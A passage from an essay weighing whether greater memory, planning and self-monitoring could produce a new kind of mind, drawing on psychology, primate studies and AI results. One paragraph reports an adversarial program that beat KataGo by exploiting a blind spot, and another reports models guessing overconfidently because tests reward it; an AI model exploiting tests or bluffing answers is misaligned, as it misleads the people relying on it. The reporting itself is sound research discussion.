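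Insight seems only loosely related to intelligence. Kazuhiro Ohtani and Tetsuya Hisasaka combined more than a hundred studies in 2018 and found a correlation of about 0.3 between metacognition and intelligence, so each accounts for roughly a tenth of the differences in the other. Many of those studies used questionnaires or observed how students worked, and these methods don't separate insight from accuracy very well. Fleming considers insight largely independent of intelligence when it is strictly measured. But Matthias Guggenmos found in 2021 that people's scores on strict measures change a great deal from one occasion to the next, which lowers correlations, as it does for single tests of memory and reasoning. If two sessions of an insight test correlated at only 0.4, even a perfect relationship between insight and intelligence would produce a measured correlation of at most 0.63.

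A weak correlation would support the second premise in one way, because people may be able to raise a capacity independently if it varies independently. But it would also mean that a mind with much greater reasoning power might be no better at noticing its own mistakes.

### Are clever people better at correcting themselves?

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described well-known biases to students, such as judging a decision by its outcome, and asked them how prone they and other people were to each. Students generally rated themselves as less prone than others. More able students had blind spots at least as large as other students', and often slightly larger.

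An able student who claims to be less biased than average may be right, because greater ability protects people from some biases. A more troubling result is that students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. People can admit they are as fallible as everyone else without knowing which of their conclusions are wrong.

Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a more alarming effect in a study of about 1,100 Americans, first circulated in 2013. They showed people the results of an imaginary test of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Many people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. But 25 percent of those who used it got worse, compared with 16 percent of those who did not, so the cream seems to do harm. As one would expect, people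 who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right.

Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. This time, people's politics affected their answers. Those who were poor with numbers were about 25 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. For those who were good with numbers, the gap was about 45 points. Kahan's explanation, known as motivated numeracy, is that skilled people use their skill selectively. They accept the obvious answer when they like it, but otherwise look again and find the flaw.

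Later studies have not supported the part about skill. Cody Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) found that politics biased people's answers, but not that it biased numerate people more. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. So it is doubtful that numerical skill makes people more partisan, but these replications are not evidence that it makes them less partisan either.

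Ballarini and Sloman also found that when they made people consider competing interpretations of the figures before answering, numerate participants were more likely than others to choose the correct one, even when it contradicted their politics. They could correct themselves but did not do so until something prompted them. The superforecasters were prompted by events, which eventually showed them how wrong they had been. Greater reasoning power probably makes people better at correcting a mistake once they suspect it, but there is little evidence that it makes them suspect the right things.

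### A plan of 693 steps

Deep planning and self-monitoring should be worth more together than apart. Suppose someone performs each step of a plan correctly 99 percent of the time, and a single uncorrected slip ruins the plan. If she corrects none of her slips, a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about one half at 69 steps. Planning 500 steps ahead would then be of little use to her, because she would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

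Now suppose she catches and repairs nine of every ten slips. Only one step in a thousand then stays wrong, and she has an even chance of completing 693 steps, though she is no better at performing each step than before. The same calculation gives these results for other rates of catching slips.

| Share of slips caught and repaired | Steps with an even chance of success | Chance of completing 500 steps |
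|---|---|---|
| none | 69 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 138 | 8% |
| 80% | 346 | 37% |
| 90% | 693 | 61% |
| 95% | 1,386 | 78% |
| 99% | 6,931 | 95% |

Each time a planner halves the number of slips she misses, the length of plan she can manage doubles. Catching 95 percent of slips instead of 90 therefore helps as much, in proportion, as catching 50 percent instead of none. Unusually, the gains do not shrink near the top of the scale.

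But the calculation assumes that slips are independent, that every step is equally hard and that repairs take no time or effort. Clustered slips do less harm than the formula implies, because they spoil fewer plans. A much worse problem arises when the checker shares the misunderstanding that caused the slip. Suppose that nine slips in ten are careless and the tenth comes from a false belief. One careful check might catch all the careless ones. If all slips were alike, a second check as good as the first would extend the plan from 693 steps to 6,931, but here it would add nothing, because the same false belief would make the same step look right again. The bias blind spot and the handgun data suggest that such errors are common even among able people.

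If some steps in a plan are harder than others, a single step may determine whether the plan succeeds. A plan with 68 easy steps and one that works half the time has at best an even chance of success, however carefully the easy steps are carried out. Noticing the problem may not help either. A doctor may recognize that she cannot tell which of two illnesses a patient has, but recognizing this does not give her the diagnosis.

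Repairs can take little extra work. A plan of 693 steps would contain about seven slips, and if she caught six of them and needed ten steps to repair each one, she would add 60 steps. But if she notices a slip only at the end, she may have to redo everything that followed it.

False alarms can do more damage. If she also doubts one in twenty of the steps she got right, and spoils one in ten of those by trying to fix them, her even-chance length falls from 693 steps to about 116. Like Anna, she has to doubt the right steps, not just more of them, and intelligence does not seem to guarantee that kind of insight.

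With those cautions, the example shows how a smooth gain can look like a new ability. Someone watching her attempt 500-step problems would see her go from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. That fits the threshold reading, but only because all the problems are the same length. If their lengths varied widely, each improvement would let her solve a few more, and nobody would notice a jump.

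The example doesn't support the in-principle reading, since she performs the same steps as before and anyone could follow them. Its fit with the in-practice reading depends on whether the work can be checked in stages. If someone who catches none of her own slips can test her work after every 50 steps and repeat any stage that failed, she will usually complete each stage within two attempts and will need only about 830 steps on average to finish all 500.

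With some plans, you can't tell whether they have worked until the end. If a 500-step plan took ten years to show a result, someone who caught no slips would need about 150 attempts on average, or 1,500 years, while someone who caught nine in ten would need fewer than two attempts. That difference would count as exceeding the human range in practice if people had to work this way, but they could run several attempts at once or ask colleagues with different blind spots to check each step.

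## Whether more capacity has produced a new kind of mind before

The planners and forecasters in these studies differ from one another much less than people differ from other animals. Chimpanzees apparently cannot learn algebra no matter how long anyone teaches them, so the in-principle reading seems true of at least one pair of minds. If human intelligence came from having more of the capacities chimpanzees have, then extra capacity has already produced a new kind of mind once, which would be the best support anyone has for the fourth premise of the extrapolation.

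### More of the same

*Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) argues that evolution raised the brain's general capacity, meaning how much information it can store and pass between its systems in a given time, and that humans' special abilities followed. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says that "differences in degree lead to differences in the kind". Most other theories of what makes humans special pick out one ability, such as grammar, imitation or understanding what others believe, and the paper rejects all of these.

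If they are right, humans should beat other animals even at simple tasks that need no grammar or insight into other minds. In one such task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to get 90 percent right, and chimpanzees needed 2,208. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials.

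An analysis of 108 experiments on 14 species found a similar gap in learning sequences. Rats needed thousands of trials to exceed 50 percent accuracy in telling two three-item sequences apart. Pigeons reached 95 percent in 300 trials and then hardly improved over the next 2,000, while people got nearly everything right within 10. In another comparison, people needed 30 trials to reach 90 percent and macaques needed 400. Memories also fade about three times as fast in monkeys as in people, and about three times as fast in pigeons as in monkeys.

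These results count against the idea that a single special talent explains human intelligence, because a talent for grammar, for example, would not help much with wooden blocks. They are weaker evidence that the difference is one of capacity, because a four-year-old has probably played odd-one-out games and may only have to work out which familiar rule the experimenter has in mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the children's lead.

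### When a rule becomes worth having

Cantlon and Piantadosi use a computer model to show how a little more memory could make a large difference. The model looks for rules in sequences. Given the letters abbabbabb, it can either memorise all nine or store the rule "repeat abb three times". The rule is more useful because it also predicts what comes next. The model builds its rules from a few basic operations, such as joining two items, repeating a group or reversing it, and it stores a rule instead of the sequence only if the rule is shorter.

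Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every possible sequence with the shortest rule that would produce it, and found that rules generally start to save space only when memory can hold more than four or five items. Below that, even a perfect learner could do little better than memorise what it saw. For example, if each letter, number and instruction takes up one unit of memory, the rule "repeat ab twice" takes four units (repeat, a, b and 2), which is no shorter than the sequence abab. The sequence ababab takes six units, but the rule "repeat ab three times" still takes only four.

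The exact number depends on which operations the learner starts with. An animal with a built-in instruction for alternating two things could describe ababab more briefly and might notice the pattern with less memory. So in the model, a better algorithm can make up for a smaller memory.

In the model, the first threshold also seems unlike any later one. A rule that takes 20 units is worth storing only for a learner who can take in at least 21 items, so a mind that held forty items would find rules that a mind that held ten would miss. Both of those minds find rules, so the difference between them looks like one of range. A mind that holds three items finds almost none, so the step from there to finding some looks like a change of kind.

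A small fixed memory is enough for the even-or-odd puzzle but not for matching brackets. Cantlon and Piantadosi support the model with a theorem from computer science. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of its input's length, the computer can only handle patterns like the even-or-odd one. They take this as proof that a small increase in memory can bring a qualitative jump.

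But the theorem is about how memory grows with the input. It puts a mind that holds four items in the same class as one that holds forty, because both have fixed memories. Someone who can always get more paper is in a higher class. The theorem is therefore more relevant to writing than to the difference between a chimpanzee's memory and ours.

### Species and people

The extrapolation starts from differences among people, but Cantlon and Piantadosi state that they make no argument about those. They say that differences within a species may not have the same causes as differences between species. For example, humans might surpass chimpanzees because they have more neurons in the cortex (the brain's outer layer), while one human might surpass another because she carries fewer harmful mutations. In that case, the comparison with chimpanzees would not extend the trend among people.

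Most adults can hold between three and five chunks in memory, and baboons can reliably remember sequences of three or four locations. Nearly all people at the bottom of the human range can still learn grammar and understand analogies, which they should be unable to do if memory for one or two more items separated one kind of mind from another. So a test of how many items someone can hold is probably not a very good measure of whatever changed between apes and humans.

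Someone could extrapolate from differences between species instead of differences between people, along a line from monkeys to apes to humans and beyond. This argument avoids the problem of broken rocket cars, since a chimpanzee is not a damaged human. But it would need a gain across the whole brain. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a better system for one task helps little unless it can pass information to the systems for learning, memory and inference. The second doctor's larger memory is not a gain across the whole brain. Their theory therefore supports the fourth premise, that more capacity can change the kind of mind, but weakens the second, which requires that one capacity can be raised separately from the rest.

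### The chimpanzee who remembered numerals

Newspapers have often reported that chimpanzees have better working memories than people. If that were true, it would be a serious problem for the theory. The claim comes from *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007). The researchers showed five numerals on a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second, then covered them with white squares. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu touched the squares in the right order about 79 percent of the time, and none of the nine human adults came close.

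But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and he was compared with people who had not practised. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people trained on the task became as accurate as Ayumu. In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010), two trained students did substantially better than he had. Four trained people are enough to refute the claim that no human can match him, but not to compare the two species on average. Matsuzawa reported in 2009 that chimpanzees could do the task with eight numerals at 80 percent accuracy, which is a harder test than the five numerals Silberberg and Kearns used.

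Some chimpanzees may respond faster than people in a number-sequence task. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu and another chimpanzee responded in about 0.7 seconds, while untrained adults took between 1 and 1.5 seconds. Two other chimpanzees performed much as the people did.

Researchers still disagree about how many items a chimpanzee can hold in working memory. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a study in which chimpanzees searched containers for food and had to remember which they had already tried. Some remembered at least their last four choices. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed this study along with others and estimated the chimpanzee's capacity at two items, give or take one. Such estimates depend on how much of an animal's success a researcher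 attributes to luck or to habits such as searching in a fixed order.

Read and colleagues compare their figure for chimpanzees with Miller's seven for humans, which may exaggerate the gap. By Cowan's stricter estimate of four, people hold about twice as much as chimpanzees. People are clearly ahead on most other memory tasks. When turning over cards to find pairs, people can keep track of more than 12 cards, while chimpanzees struggle with four.

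### Relations, imitation and culture

In 2008, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that the human mind differs in kind because only humans can reason about relations between relations. A person can see, for example, that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, accounts of this type trace many other human abilities to this one, including causal reasoning, metacognition and an understanding of other minds. If Penn and his colleagues are right, our ancestors gained a new ability, and more of what chimpanzees have would not have been enough to produce the human mind.

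Researchers test for this ability by showing an animal two identical shapes and asking it to choose between another identical pair and a pair that differs. Neither choice contains the original shapes, so the animal has to match the relation. Apes and children under five often fail. But chimpanzees succeed after learning tokens that stand for "same" and "different", and crows and their relatives can learn similar tasks without language. Cantlon and Piantadosi think a token helps because it turns a relation into a single item, which leaves more capacity for comparing it with another. Penn and his colleagues reply that an animal could pass by noticing how varied each pair looks, since two identical shapes have no variety. That method would not solve the analogy between the doghouse and the birdhouse, and no other animal has clearly shown that it understands analogies of that kind.

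Other researchers consider social learning most important. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about two-thirds right. On tasks that involved learning from others, communicating or reading intentions, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third.

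This pattern is hard to explain with a theory of general capacity, because a child with more capacity should have done better on the physical tasks too. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that social learning is harder because the learner has to follow someone else's demonstration at someone else's pace. That may explain part of the pattern. But the gap in the social tasks may also be partly an effect of the method, because people ran the tests and apes might do better if other apes demonstrated the solutions.

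Children are also surprisingly poor inventors. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, report that children rarely outdo other flexible tool users at making a tool unaided until they are eight or nine. One test is to bend a wire into a hook, which a crow has done. Yet two-year-olds quickly learn to use tools by watching others, and children copy even pointless steps that chimpanzees skip, such as tapping a box before raking out the reward. Copying every step is a good way to learn a technique whose workings nobody can see.

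The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans succeed far more because of this inherited knowledge than because of individual cleverness. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. The explorers had human brains but lacked the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations. They ate a plant called nardoo, as the Yandruwandha did, but Henrich thinks they didn't prepare it in the way that removes its poison.

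Even the idea of an exact number may depend on culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites research showing that this idea, which psychologists once thought everyone had, depends on having words for numbers. Much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer may therefore come from what other people have taught the engineer. If so, comparing the two greatly exaggerates what more capacity in a single brain can do.

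Culture cannot be the whole explanation, though, because apes who grow up among people and learn symbols do not become like people. In one study, a child and a bonobo began language training at three months old. During nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could carry out instructions much longer than anything he produced, but he had trouble with requests to fetch two things at once, as one would expect if he had too little capacity.

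Laland and Seed conclude that no single trait found only in humans explains our abilities, and that several unusually strong abilities reinforce one another. Planning is one of these abilities. In one experiment, children aged three or four held a hand under each of two exits when a reward might fall from either, and apes did not. But a plan that depends on several people also requires language, and judging whether it will work requires self-monitoring. Their account allows for a larger general capacity, but only as one cause among several.

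### A brain four times the size

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, doubts that hardware explains the gap between human and chimpanzee intelligence. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. If a generation lasts 20 years, a brain needs to grow by only about 0.0006 percent per generation to quadruple in five million years. Chicken breeders have produced far faster changes. Yudkowsky argues that if a scaled-up ape brain could think like a human one, our ancestors would probably have evolved one much sooner. He concludes that most of the difference is in the brain's algorithms.

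Another possible explanation for the slow growth is that larger brains needed more energy and made birth more dangerous. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky is aware of the problem with birth, but he points out that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

Comparisons with other species support his doubts about size. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that the number of neurons in the cortex matters more than weight, and humans have about 16 billion to the elephant's 6 billion. But Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion. These whales may be cleverer than anyone realises, but if they cannot do what people do, a large number of cortical neurons is not enough to produce those abilities.

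A rhesus monkey's brain is about a quarter the size of a chimpanzee's, so brain size increases at least as much, in proportion, from monkey to chimpanzee as from chimpanzee to human. Yet chimpanzees needed only about a third fewer trials than monkeys to learn which object was the odd one out, and 23 times as many as six-year-old children. Perhaps a threshold lies between chimpanzees and humans, or perhaps language, teaching and better algorithms explain the larger gain in humans.

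Yudkowsky sees one sign that more capacity keeps helping. When an improved algorithm let our ancestors do the same thinking with less energy, they could have evolved smaller brains. Their brains grew instead, so the benefit of extra thinking must have outweighed the energy it used. This supports the third premise for most of human evolution. But natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving children, and bigger brains may have done that by helping our ancestors outwit rivals, which doesn't necessarily make anyone better at algebra.

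### How capacity grows in children

Every child's working memory grows from something like a chimpanzee's to an adult's, so children may show what happens as capacity increases. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought their reasoning develops in stages. A five-year-old who looks at a balance scale usually says the side with more weights will go down. Older children also consider how far each weight is from the middle, and eventually they combine weight and distance.

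In 1970, Juan Pascual-Leone proposed that growing capacity drives these changes. He thought children can coordinate one idea at about age three and one more every two years, until they reach seven ideas at about age 15. Each increase lets them solve new kinds of problem, much as the threshold reading describes.

Robbie Case, who developed the theory further, thought total capacity stays the same while each mental operation comes to use less of it. In 1982, he and two colleagues taught adults to count with nonsense words. The adults then counted about as slowly as six-year-olds and could remember only about as many totals. If Case was right, children improve because they get faster and more practised, and an engineer might achieve the same result without a larger memory.

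Read and colleagues found that capacity grows steadily. How long infants could remember where something was hidden rose in a nearly straight line from seven to twelve months. They extended this line to puberty and compared it with 12 studies of older children, all of which also showed straight-line growth. If capacity reaches seven items at age 12, the line implies a gain of about 0.6 items a year. They rescaled each study so that its average fell on the line, which makes a match more likely. But a separate study of children aged 4 to 12 also found nearly straight-line growth until about age 11.

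Steady growth in capacity is compatible with Pascual-Leone's theory if reasoning improves in jumps, as it sometimes does on single tasks. Han van der Maas and Peter Molenaar argued in 1992 that children's scores on some of Piaget's tasks cluster near zero and near full marks, with few in between, as they would if children changed suddenly from one way of thinking to another.

The jumps happen at different ages for different tasks. Children may understand that rearranging counters leaves their number unchanged years before they understand that reshaping a ball of clay leaves its weight unchanged. In 1971, Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso found that four-year-olds could work out which of two sticks was longer from comparisons with other sticks, once they had practised enough to remember those comparisons. Piaget thought children could not do this until several years later. Robert Siegler found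 that a child may solve a problem one way on Monday and a less advanced way on Wednesday.

The ages at which children gain these abilities are uncertain even within a single theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite research that puts the ability to relate four things at age 11, but they themselves suggest that children can represent rules across four items between ages three and five. They also report that the ability to combine relations accounts for 80 percent of the age-related improvement in three- to five-year-olds' understanding of false beliefs. The link is close, but children's language and experience also grow at that age.

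Child development is therefore good evidence that growing capacity can bring sudden success on a particular problem, but poor evidence that it transforms the whole mind at once. Adults can do many things that no three-year-old can, but nobody can identify a single year in which a child becomes a different kind of thinker.

### Is there reason to expect another threshold?

Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but finds it very hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already crossed them all. He thinks we may have only just crossed some of them. For example, people can pass on knowledge, but they cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another.

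Suppose each generation makes 100 discoveries and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on nothing, no generation knows more than 100 things. If it passes on half, knowledge levels off at 200 things. At 90 percent it levels off at 1,000, and at 99 percent at 10,000. Most of the gain comes long after the species first learns to share knowledge, which fits Yudkowsky's point that the printing press seems to have changed civilisation more than writing did. But the calculation assumes that somebody can learn and use all of that knowledge, and the gains come from better sharing rather than a larger memory.

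Humans may not be the first primates to have developed a new kind of mind. In one test, an animal learns that food is under one of two objects, and the experimenter then moves the food to the other. Lemurs and their relatives have to learn the new location from scratch after each switch. Apes learn a general rule, such as changing their choice after it fails, and adapt quickly. If this difference between lemurs and apes is one of kind, then at least two such changes have happened among primates, and a third seems less far-fetched than it would if ours were the only one.

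Two cases are very few, and biologists recognize them in hindsight. Nobody observing apes ten million years ago could have predicted how much more capacity would lead to algebra, or known whether capacity was what the apes lacked. Past thresholds are a reason not to assume that humans have passed the last one, but we can't tell from them where the next one is or whether a larger working memory would reach it.

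The comparison with apes is also a poor guide to the in-principle reading, because when our ancestors crossed their last threshold, they gained ways to work around a small memory. A person who cannot hold five things in mind can write them down, name the pattern and teach it to someone else, while a chimpanzee with the same limit gains nothing from a notebook. If the apes' main limit was that they could not do this, humans have already escaped it, and more capacity would mostly let a mind do faster, or without help, what people can already do together and on paper. A new threshold of understanding would have to involve something that neither notes nor teaching can supply, and we cannot tell from the comparison with apes what that would be.

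## What machines with more than human capacity have shown

Machines already exceed the human range in some of these capacities, so they can test the extrapolation more directly than apes or children can. The test is only partial, because machines also differ from people in design and training. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of human writing, and its developers then train it further to solve problems. It differs from a person in memory, knowledge, speed and the design of the whole mind at once. Its larger memory may therefore not be the reason if it does better than a person, and a larger memory might still help a mind of a different design even if the model does worse.

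Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn testers not to conclude that a system lacks general intelligence because it makes a blunder few people would make, or that it will do well on other kinds of task because it excels at one. Pothos and Widdows think machines exceed people in essentially every measure of processing, including speed and memory. Whether machines exceed people in memory, however, depends on what they have to do with the information.

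### Holding a million words

A context window is the amount of text a language model can take into account at once. Several current models have windows of about a million tokens (words or parts of words), enough to hold all of *War and Peace*. The doctor's forty facts would fill a tiny part of such a window.

A model may fail to use a fact that is in its window. In a 2025 test called NoLiMa, Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, a model might have to work out which character has been to Dresden from a sentence about someone who lives next to the Semper Opera House. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a window of 128,000 tokens, got 99 percent right on short texts but 70 percent on texts of 32,000 tokens.

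Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Sun (2025) tested updating, which is closer to what psychologists mean by working memory. For example, a file might give a patient's blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, and someone asks for the latest reading. Wang and Sun gave models long, similar lists in which many quantities kept changing. The more often the values changed, the more often the models gave an old one. Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of changes doubled, until it approached zero. It fell more slowly in larger models, but a longer context window did not help.

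Oberauer's participants made similar mistakes when they remembered which words they had seen but not where each belonged. So an engineer can give a machine far more storage than any person has without a matching ability to track how the stored items are related. This supports the psychologists who doubt that storage is what limits reasoning.

This weakness can be reduced. In another test, a model must find the reply to one of eight nearly identical requests in a conversation of up to a million tokens. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on the longest version, against 18.5 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own models, but the size of the gain suggests that better training can help a model make better use of a window of the same length.

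In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI systems on ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, each worth up to ten points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 for working memory (which included memory for sounds and images), and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues see long context windows partly as a way to compensate for the inability to store new memories. A person with such a profile would be very unusual, which supports Chalmers's warning about applying human correlations to machines.

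Some of the differences come from design. In 2025, Jen-tse Huang and colleagues asked models to think of a number and then asked whether it was 1, 2, 3 and so on. Many models said no to nearly every number. A person playing this game holds the number in mind, but a model may have only the text of the conversation to refer back to.

Language models, like people with pencil and paper, benefit from writing out their working. The even-or-odd puzzle is hard for them to learn if they have to answer immediately, but much easier if they can write out the steps first.

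### Looking further ahead

Game programs provide a cleaner test of planning, because an engineer can change how far a program searches without changing anything else. In 2017, Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that had learned only by playing against itself. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with its search on, but only 3,055 with its search off, when it chose moves by immediate judgement. By the Elo formula, the odds of the searching version beating the other are about 200,000 to one.

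This strongly supports the second premise of the extrapolation, at least for planning in a game with fixed rules. The two versions had the same knowledge, and the one that looked ahead was far stronger. The exact rating gap is less certain because it comes from matches between programs.

Chess programs seem to gain less from each additional move they search ahead. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that searching one move deeper added roughly 200 Elo points to a program's rating. In 2013, Diogo Ferreira studied a much stronger program and estimated the gain at about 66 Elo points, enough to score 59 percent against a version that searched one move less. The programs differed in other ways too, so the two figures don't precisely measure the decline.

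Better judgement can also make up for a great deal of search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for several games, examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program, examined 60 million. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Like a chess master, it made up for examining fewer positions by judging better which ones were worth examining.

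### Carrying out longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could carry out a plan they were given. They gave each model a list of words with numbers attached, then told it which words to look up and add to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, even when smaller ones got nearly every individual step right. This is what we would expect, since small differences in accuracy at each step compound over a long task.

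But accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when the text already contained their earlier ones, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided the problem. GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in one go, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon using real tasks, most of them in software. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's estimate was about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, though a later correction lowered some recent estimates by up to 20 percent. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours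 are unreliable because its current test includes too few long tasks.

A long time horizon does not require deep planning. A programmer who works for 16 hours may run the code every few minutes and fix whatever fails, and a model can do the same. Length is also only part of what makes a task hard. METR's first estimate of GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50 percent chance of success, but only about 25 minutes for an 80 percent chance. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the second figure would be about 44 minutes. Some short tasks must therefore be hard for reasons other than their length.

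### Noticing mistakes

Self-monitoring has improved too, but less evenly. In 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined the other 52 percent. The two gave about the same number of right answers, but when the newer model answered, it was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the older one. OpenAI's researchers blame overconfidence partly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward developers for building models that guess.

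Models can also miss mistakes in their own work that they would catch in someone else's. Ken Tsui (2025) put the same errors in a model's own answer or a message from the user. Of the errors they could correct in the user's message, the 14 models tested left about 64 percent uncorrected in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of these failures. The numerate people in Ballarini and Sloman's experiment needed a similar prompt.

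Research mathematics provides more recent evidence. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI proof checker, which found a significant mistake in each of eleven papers released by OpenAI that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three further reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

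Several checks by similar systems can therefore miss the same errors, just as several people can share a false belief. But OSVerify runs on leading AI models, so such models were apparently able to find these errors, and whether they did depended on how people used them.

More search does not remove every weakness in a program. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo did not detect in time. KataGo still lost most games when it could examine ten million positions before each move. People have since beaten KataGo in the same way.

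### Can people learn what a machine has found?

These results show that a machine can do more than any person, but not whether it has ideas that people could not understand. Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere tested this in a 2025 study of chess concepts from AlphaZero. They looked for patterns of activity inside the program that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that were hard to describe in terms of human games but that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

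Four grandmasters tried puzzles that depended on these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have made, and then tried new puzzles. All four improved, by very different amounts. They learned from the moves without any explanation in words, which suggests that much of the gap between a superhuman program and a top player can be closed by teaching.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles. It also could not have found a concept that people are unable to learn, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded any that the weaker program could not learn. The study shows only that people can learn some of what AlphaZero found.

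Evidence from Go covers many more players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to judge the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Play had improved little for decades, but it got much better after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had played in the same position before, and these moves tended to be good.

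Some players may have just memorised what programs recommended. But professionals had studied the game intensively for generations without finding these moves, then adopted them within a few years of seeing machines play. The history of calculus is similar.

### The mathematics of 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The people who set the problems know the answers. The best system solved about 5 percent when Epoch launched the set in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. But the same model solved only two of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős when Epoch gave it a fixed budget for them.

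The two results are compatible, because open problems are those that people have tried and failed to solve. The contrast shows that a nearly perfect score on one test may reveal little about performance on harder questions. The rise from 5 percent to 97.6 percent is not good evidence of a threshold, because a fixed set of problems works like the high-jump bar.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, describes a well-controlled test called First Proof in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Four publicly available AI systems tried them, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor changes, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Tao warns that most other evidence is less reliable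 because companies announce successes more often than failures.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids can break down. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group answered a different problem, the model solved roughly 9 percent of the problems.

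The most celebrated result of the October release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, all the important zeros of a certain function have a first coordinate of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, in which that coordinate is never greater than 7/8. This implies that the number of primes up to 10²⁴ differs from the standard estimate by at most about 10²¹, ignoring smaller factors. The full hypothesis would lower that limit to about 10¹².

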